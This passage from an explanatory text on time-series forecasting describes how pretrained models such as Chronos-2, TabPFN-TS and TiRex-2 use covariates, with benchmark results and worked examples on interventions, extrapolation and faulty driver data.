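The percentages are the most that past flow could explain without a weather forecast. In the slowest catchment, a gauge reading still helps a great deal in forecasting flow ten days ahead, and it corrects for rain that the weather stations missed. In the two fastest catchments, most of tomorrow's flow depends on rain that has not fallen yet, which only a weather forecast can help predict.

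## 2025 to 2026: Pretrained models that accept outside variables

Chronos-2 used weather records to forecast German rivers without further training, which few earlier pretrained models could have done. In October 2025, Ansari and colleagues compared the abilities of ten pretrained forecasting models. Five, including the first TiRex, accepted only the series' own past values. Moirai was an early model that accepted outside variables, but its second version dropped support for them.

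Covariates are difficult for a pretrained model to use because its weights stay fixed after training. In a regression, the forecaster estimates a coefficient for price from sales data. A pretrained model may get a price in one task, a temperature in the next and a useless series in the one after that, so it has to infer each relationship from the history supplied with the task, which researchers call in-context learning. Training a model to do this requires many examples of series with informative covariates, but large public collections consist mostly of single series.

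### How Chronos-2 combines series

Chronos-2 is a transformer with 120 million weights. It rescales each series by its own mean and standard deviation, cuts it into short stretches and turns each stretch into a vector. Two kinds of layer then alternate. Time attention combines different stretches of the same series, much as an autoregression combines lags. Group attention combines different series over the same stretch of time, such as sales and promotions in the same week.

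The forecaster decides which series to group, and a group can contain the target, its covariates and other series that might behave similarly. A marker shows which values are available, since the target and any past-only covariates are blank over the forecast period.

Attention can replace a coefficient, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a shop sold 100 units on ordinary days and 130 on promotion days, and it plans a promotion tomorrow. The model compares tomorrow's promotion value with past ones and might put 90 percent of its weight on past promotion days and 10 percent on the others. The forecast is then 0.9 × 130 + 0.1 × 100 = 127 units. Real attention layers are more flexible than a weighted average of past sales, but their weights also depend on the data in the task.

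Ansari and colleagues lacked real examples for training, so they linked unrelated artificial series at random. Some links take effect immediately, as when a holiday affects every store on the same day, and others after a delay, as when advertising comes before sales.

### What covariates add on fev-bench

The usual test for such models is fev-bench, which has 100 forecasting tasks from fields such as energy, retail, economics and health. Sixty-eight tasks involve several related variables, and fewer than half of the 100 include covariates. Its sources include the M5 and electricity price data covered earlier.

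Turning on group attention raised Chronos-2's average skill score over the 100 tasks, measured against seasonal persistence, by 4.1 percentage points. It also raised the model's win rate in head-to-head comparisons by 10.7 points. These gains combine the effects of covariates and related series, so outside causes alone probably contributed less. But the average also includes tasks with no covariates or related series to add, which lower it.

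The gain is nearly as large as Chronos-2's lead of about five points over the best rival pretrained models, which used only each series' past. Much of that lead therefore seems to come from the extra inputs, as Moretti and colleagues found when they gave the same calendar data to competing networks.

Two examples in Ansari and colleagues' paper show how outside variables and related series differ as sources of information. In the first, a store closes for an extended period. Past sales alone don't show why sales stopped, so the model's forecast becomes very uncertain. Given a variable that shows when the store is open, the model forecasts zero sales during the closure and a recovery on the right day. In the second, the model forecasts prices for 110 groups of German consumer goods. It is about as accurate as ARIMA and exponential smoothing when it forecasts each group separately, but more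 accurate than both on most items when it forecasts related goods together, even though the data include no outside causes.

### TabPFN-TS: forecasting as regression

Hoo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *From Tables to Time*, took a different route to covariates. They started with TabPFN-v2, a small model trained on millions of artificial regression problems and no time series. Given a table of inputs and outcomes, it predicts the outcome for new rows. Their extension, TabPFN-TS, turns a series into such a table, with one row per time step:

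| Day | Day of the week | Promotion | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday | no | 100 |
| 2 | Tuesday | yes | 130 |
| 3 | Wednesday | no | 100 |
| 4 | Thursday | yes | to be forecast |

The real table has a running count of steps, waves that represent the calendar, other cycles that a program detects in the series, and any covariates. Hoo and colleagues left out lags because a forecast several steps ahead would need lagged values that don't exist yet, and feeding forecasts back in would be slow. The series' past values still serve as worked examples, but not as inputs.

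This design needs a value in every column of the future rows, so it can use planned promotions but not covariates known only for the past. It also cannot continue a trend beyond the range of values in the series. On 28 fev-bench tasks with known-future covariates, TabPFN-TS was the most accurate of the models tested in 2025. It was the only one that could use those covariates, so the result is stronger evidence for including them than for using regression.

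### TimesFM-3, Timestral and TiRex-2

Other developers soon added covariates. Google released TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026, and Google Research's *TimesFM-3* says it forecasts several variables in a single pass. According to DataNorth's *Google releases TimesFM-3*, Google ranked it first among pretrained models on the fev-bench, GIFT-Eval and TIME collections. It was competitive when given a single series and improved when given related series and covariates. Six weeks later, Mistral's *Introducing Timestral* (2026) reported that a model with 209 million weights ranked first on the same three collections. The model accepts both past-only and known-future covariates.

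Most of these models are transformers, but Podest, Pichler and colleagues (2026, *TiRex-2*) built theirs from xLSTM, an extended version of the LSTM. Sepp Hochreiter, who co-invented the LSTM, co-wrote the paper. Like the LSTM, TiRex-2 carries a state, so it processes a new batch of readings in the same time however long the history is, whereas a transformer's work grows with the length of the history. Podest and colleagues fed the network 32 million steps in a row and saw no loss of accuracy.

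TiRex-2 processes the target and any past-only covariates forwards in time, but it processes known-future covariates in both directions. This matters when people react to an event before it happens. If a shop announces a sale for Friday, customers may put off buying on Wednesday, and a network that had processed prices only up to Wednesday would miss that effect.

In TiRex-2, information can pass from covariates to the target but not back. Podest and colleagues used this rule to keep later values of the target from leaking into earlier positions during training through a covariate that the network processes backwards. The rule doesn't make a covariate a cause, although the one-way flow resembles the definition of a driver. On fev-bench, Chronos-2 has a higher skill score than TiRex-2, but it uses about twice as many weights.

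### Targets built from their covariates

A good average score on fev-bench doesn't show how well a model uses covariates, because nobody knows how accurate the best possible forecast of those series would be. In May 2026, Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues, most of them from the French electricity company EDF, constructed targets that the covariates determine exactly (*Investigating Simple Target-Covariate Relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS*). They supplied the covariates for the whole forecast period, so a perfect forecast was possible.

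In the simplest test, the covariate was a copy of the target. In another, the target was calculated from three real series as the square root of road traffic, plus electricity use, minus the square of solar output. The table gives mean squared errors, relative to the variance of the target's history, for forecasts of the next two weeks from eight weeks of hourly data.

| Target | Chronos-2, no covariates | Chronos-2, covariates | TabPFN-TS, no covariates | TabPFN-TS, covariates |
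|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, with a copy | 0.204 | 0.009 | 0.237 | 0.006 |
| Solar output, with a copy | 0.150 | 0.046 | 0.242 | 0.000 |
| Traffic, with a copy | 0.233 | 0.028 | 0.289 | 0.004 |
| Combination of all three | 0.188 | 0.194 | 0.238 | 0.001 |

Chronos-2 made good use of the copies, though it still missed part of the solar output. On the combined target, the covariates did not help it at all. TabPFN-TS forecast that target almost perfectly, and did nearly as well after Berthelier and colleagues removed its calendar inputs. The combined target is ideal for regression because its relationship to the covariates has no noise and does not depend on past values. With only 24 hours of history, both models did badly even when they had a copy of the target, because one day contains little evidence that the two series match.

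Another trial gave the target a memory. Berthelier and colleagues generated it from

z(t) = a + b·x(t) + c·y(t)² + φ·z(t−1)

where x and y are the covariates, and raised the lag coefficient φ in steps from 0 to 0.8. TabPFN was better when φ was 0. As φ rose, the advantage passed to Chronos-2.

TabPFN uses no lags, which explains much of this. If the covariates vary independently from step to step, their current values account for a share 1 − φ² of the variance of z. The remaining φ² comes from earlier covariate values, which affect the current z through its lagged value.

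| Lag coefficient φ | Share of variance from current covariates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 96% |
| 0.4 | 84% |
| 0.6 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 36% |

The covariates in the trial were mostly autocorrelated, so their current values contained some information about earlier ones and the real loss was probably smaller. TabPFN also had no time inputs, so it treated the rows as an unordered list. A forecaster could recover much of the loss by adding columns for earlier covariate values. With independent covariates and φ = 0.8, the current values and the five before them account for 93 percent of the variance. The British grid operator's effective temperature is a compact way to include earlier values.

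### Covariates that reveal the future

Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, tested past-only covariates with SimpleTimeBench, a collection of very simple series. In one test, the target is a random walk and the covariate is the same walk 48 steps ahead of it, so the last 48 values of the covariate are the 48 values the model has to forecast. A regression of the target on the covariate's value 48 steps earlier would make no errors.

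Adding the covariate reduced Chronos-2's error only slightly, from 1.02 to 0.98 times that of persistence. Two other pretrained models, Moirai and Toto, also made little use of such covariates.

Ghoroghchian and colleagues then compared Chronos-2 with DLinear, an 840-weight linear model they trained on each data set. One task was to forecast hourly flow on the Delaware River, using a covariate from a gauge 100 miles away whose readings run about 14 hours ahead. The other was to forecast NVIDIA's share price, using the future price itself as the leading covariate. The table gives scaled absolute errors.

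| Data | DLinear, no covariate | DLinear, covariate | Chronos-2, no covariate | Chronos-2, covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware River | 8.82 | 6.69 | 7.16 | 6.74 |
| NVIDIA share price | 11.29 | 4.29 | 10.56 | 9.90 |

On the river, the covariate improved DLinear by 24.2 percent and Chronos-2 by 5.9 percent, but with it their errors differ by less than 1 percent. Chronos-2 was much better without the covariate, so it had less room to improve. Rain and tributaries between the gauges may also limit what any model can learn from upstream data. The share price is much clearer evidence that Chronos-2 makes limited use of the covariate, because the covariate contained the answer and Chronos-2 improved by only 6.3 percent.

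The difference between past-only and known-future covariates explains much of the gap between these failures and Chronos-2's success with German weather and with copies of a target. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave Chronos-2 a copy of a random walk that extended over the forecast period, it forecast the walk almost perfectly. Group attention compares series over the same stretch of time, so it can match a future covariate value directly to the target. With a leading covariate, the model also has to find the delay and carry each value forward by that amount. The design can do this to some extent. Further training on series with leading covariates lowered Chronos-2's error relative to persistence by 24 percent, but training on all of SimpleTimeBench at once brought only small gains.

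A forecaster who knows the delay can instead shift the upstream readings forward by 14 hours, which makes them a known-future covariate for the next 14 hours. The results with known-future copies suggest that Chronos-2 would then use the readings better.

A small gain is normal from most past-only covariates, but not from a perfect leading indicator, which already contains the series' future values. In the hidden-driver example, measuring the driver up to today removes only 15 percent of the one-step-ahead error variance that remains after using the series' lags. On GIFT-Eval, past covariates lowered Chronos-2's scaled error from 0.81 to 0.77. Ansari and colleagues also show an electricity forecast that improved with past weather data and further with future weather data.

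The distinction doesn't explain the result for Berthelier and colleagues' combined target, where Chronos-2 got slightly worse with covariates even though all three covered the forecast period. They suggest that TabPFN-TS benefits from its training on regression problems. That fits the result, but a forecaster can't use it to predict which real covariates Chronos-2 will fail to use. The only safe way to find out is to run the model on past data with and without the covariates.

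### Driver values that the history does not contain

Such a test on past data covers only conditions that have already occurred, but a planner often wants to know about a larger discount or a stricter limit than anyone has tried. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), released in October by researchers at Google and the Canadian institute Mila, measures how well models forecast such cases. It uses series from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks, with added effects of known size. Each of the 37,665 tasks has a history of events in which one or more drivers move away from their normal values, and the model must forecast one more event. In half the design that event repeats an earlier one, and in the other half it takes the drivers beyond their past range.

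Every method did much better on repeated events, with skill scores relative to persistence of 48 to 85 percent when the history contained the driver values and −7 to 50 percent when it did not. The table shows some of the results. XGBoost builds decision trees, like those that won the Walmart competition, and TS-ICL is a pretrained forecasting model. Claude and Gemini are general language models that received the numbers as text.

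| Method | All tasks | Repeated values | New values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TS-ICL | 61.3% | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost | 42.9% | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | 49.0% | −6.7% |

Over all tasks, TimesFM-3 scored 61.6 percent, Timestral 59.2, Chronos-2 50.8 and TiRex-2 46.7. Timestral leads TimesFM-3 on fev-bench, so a high rank there doesn't guarantee the best response to a changed driver. The language models took around five minutes per series, while most of the pretrained forecasting models took less than half a second. The two regression methods were deliberately basic and used only the drivers' values at each step, not the series' past.

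Forecasting for new values of a driver is hard partly because different relationships can fit the same history. Suppose output was 100 when the driver was 1 and 141 when it was 2, and a planner wants to set the driver to 4.

| Relationship that fits both past values | Output when the driver is 4 |
|---|---|
| No further effect above 2 | 141 |
| 100 times the square root of the driver | 200 |
| Straight line | 223 |

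All three fit the past data exactly, so no method can determine from these data which is right. Decision trees give something like the first answer because their forecasts stay within the range of past outcomes, and linear regression gives the last. A third event at 3 would rule out at least two of the three. In the benchmark, as the number of past events rose from one to 64, Claude's skill on new values rose from 24 to 58 percent and Chronos-2's from 6 to 35 percent. For repeated values, a single past event was often enough.

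Changing several drivers at once makes extrapolation even harder. On new values, Claude and Gemini both had 75 percent skill with one driver, but 19 and 15 percent with five. T0-gamma, the best pretrained forecasting model on this test, scored 27 percent with five drivers, and linear regression fell from 12 to −50 percent. The number of drivers made little difference when an event repeated old values. If a price cut and an advertising campaign together once added 30 sales, repeating both should add about 30 again, whatever each contributed. To forecast the effect of a deeper price cut with the same campaign, a model has to estimate how much of the 30 came from the price cut.

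*CovNovBench* (Pan, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) followed in November 2026, with 88,476 series of river flow, tumour growth and hospital patients. It tested six models on futures in which a covariate leaves its past range or a treatment appears for the first time. The error was higher than for familiar values in 52 of 54 comparisons within the same model and data set. The table gives errors relative to the typical step-to-step change in the series' history.

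| Forecast | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|
| River flow, upstream flow within or close to its past range | 1.06 | 1.19 |
| River flow, upstream flow moderately outside it | 1.90 | 2.17 |
| River flow, upstream flow far outside it | 5.41 | 7.85 |
| Tumour size, doses within the past range | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Tumour size, doses outside it | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Tumour size, a new type of treatment after another | 1.92 | 2.16 |
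| Tumour size, first treatment of any kind | 30.83 | 27.39 |

The river data come from *CausalRivers*, a collection of readings from 666 German gauges with a map of which gauge lies upstream of which. Larger changes downstream, rather than poor use of the covariate, explain some of the increase in error on these data. When upstream flow is extreme, downstream flow also changes more, so a forecast that captures the same share of the change has a larger error on this scale. Chronos-2 predicted the direction of change correctly in 60 percent of steps in the extreme cases, compared with 53 percent for familiar values.

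The patient's history contains no information about the effect of a tumour's first treatment, as with the first factory in the step example. The very high figures may also partly reflect the smooth growth of untreated tumours, which makes the yardstick small.

### Observing a driver and setting it

Even values that appear in the history can mislead a planner if the company chose them based on the demand it expected. Suppose a shop sells 100 units in a normal week and 80 in a weak one, and a discount adds 15. The manager can predict weak weeks and offers the discount only then, so the records show sales of 100 in full-price weeks and 95 in discount weeks.

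A model that has learned from these records forecasts sales of 95 whenever it receives a planned discount. That is correct as long as the manager keeps to the old habit of discounting in weak weeks. If the manager instead offers the discount in a normal week, the shop sells 115 and the forecast is 20 too low, which is the kind of error Lucas described in his argument about policy. Anyone who used the model to judge the discount would conclude that discounts reduce sales by 5.

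Statisticians write the forecast for an observed discount as P(sales | discount) and the forecast for a discount that someone imposes as P(sales | do(discount)). Pan and colleagues point out that current pretrained models estimate the first, so their forecasts may differ from the second. The same problem arises with hospital records. Doctors give drugs that raise blood pressure to patients whose pressure is low, so a model could associate the drugs with low pressure.

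Setting a driver can raise the forecast error even when no hidden cause influenced its past values. *Causal forecasting* (Vankadara and colleagues, 2022) develops a theory of how an autoregressive model's error on observed data differs from its error under intervention. The earlier example with autocorrelated errors allows an exact calculation. In that example, the series equals x(t) plus noise, and both the driver x and the noise have variance 1 and autocorrelation 0.8. Suppose a company starts to set x at random, keeping its variance at 1. The table gives mean squared errors for the first period of the new policy, with all coefficients unchanged.

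| Variables in the forecast of y(t) | Driver follows its usual course | Company sets the driver |
|---|---|---|
| y(t−1) only | 0.72 | 2.00 |
| x(t) only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| x(t) and y(t−1) | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| x(t), x(t−1) and y(t−1) | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The lag was useful partly because x(t) used to resemble x(t−1). Once the company ends that resemblance, the error of the forecast from the lag alone almost triples. Adding today's driver value isn't enough, because the model still attributes part of the driver's effect to the lag. Only the last model, which separates the driver's effect from the persistence of the noise, is unaffected. A test on past data would not have shown that the third model's error was about to rise by more than 80 percent.

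*Causal forecasting for pricing* (Schultz and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for an online fashion retailer. It first predicts price and demand from the information available beforehand, then relates the unexpected part of demand to the unexpected part of price. In the shop example, the method would need some weeks in which the manager departed from the usual rule. If the shop makes 80 sales in a weak week at full price and 95 in a weak week with a discount, the true effect of the discount is 15 sales. The method forecast better than ordinary ones when the pricing policy changed and slightly worse when it stayed the same. A retailer that only wants to order stock under its usual policy may therefore prefer the ordinary forecast.

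Such methods are hard to test because records contain only the outcome of the action someone took. Crasson and colleagues (2024), in *Training and evaluating causal forecasting models for time-series*, looked for points where an action changes abruptly while other conditions stay almost the same. The jump in the outcome there is a reasonable estimate of the action's effect, and they compared it with the effect a model predicted.

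WhatIf-Bench avoids hidden reasons because its designers set the drivers in both the history and the future. Each history is in effect a series of experiments, which a real company seldom has, so real planning is likely to be harder than the scores suggest. Ashok and colleagues name misleading and confounded drivers as a next step.

Ansari and colleagues propose using Chronos-2 for planning by giving it hypothetical future promotions or customer numbers. Its forecasts rose and fell with these inputs, and its uncertainty range widened for a promotion that never ended, which had no precedent in the data. These responses are sensible, but nobody knows what sales would have been under the hypothetical plans. Customer numbers are also a questionable planning input because a shop can't set them directly. Advertising that brings in 20 percent more people may attract many who only browse, and sales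 would then rise by less than past records imply.

### When the covariate data are wrong

A model that relies on a driver also depends on whoever supplies the driver's data. Sensors fail, and files arrive with old or copied values, as in the Erbil temperature records. If an unnoticed fault in the hidden-driver example replaces the driver's known-future values with unrelated ones of the same variance, the mean squared error of the model that uses the driver rises from 0.25 to 2.25. A Kalman filter that uses only lags still has an error of 0.71. The lag-based forecast has the lower average error if the data are wrong more than 23 percent of the time.

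One protection is exogenous dropout, which withholds or corrupts covariates at random during training so that the model must also learn to forecast from the series' own past. Nearing and colleagues did the reverse by withholding past river flow during training. The table shows the effect of exogenous dropout in the hidden-driver example for a linear forecast that combines the supplied driver value with the Kalman filter's forecast. The linear forecast's weights are the best ones for training data in which 10 percent of the driver values are unrelated to the true ones.

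| Forecast | Error when driver data are correct | Error when driver data are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lags only | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Driver only | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Driver and lags, trained with 10 percent wrong values | 0.29 | 1.50 |

The combined forecast gives the driver value a weight of 0.74 instead of 1. This makes it slightly less accurate when the driver data are right but much more accurate when they are wrong. On average, it beats the forecast from lags alone until the data are wrong about 35 percent of the time. If the forecaster can detect the fault and mark the values as missing, a model trained with gaps can do better and fall back to 0.71. Chronos-2 and TiRex-2 both accept missing values, but a wrong value that looks normal would not be marked as missing.

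Irrelevant covariates can also harm forecasts even when the data has no errors. Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave pretrained models a straight-line series along with an unrelated one, and the forecasts from Moirai and Toto got worse.
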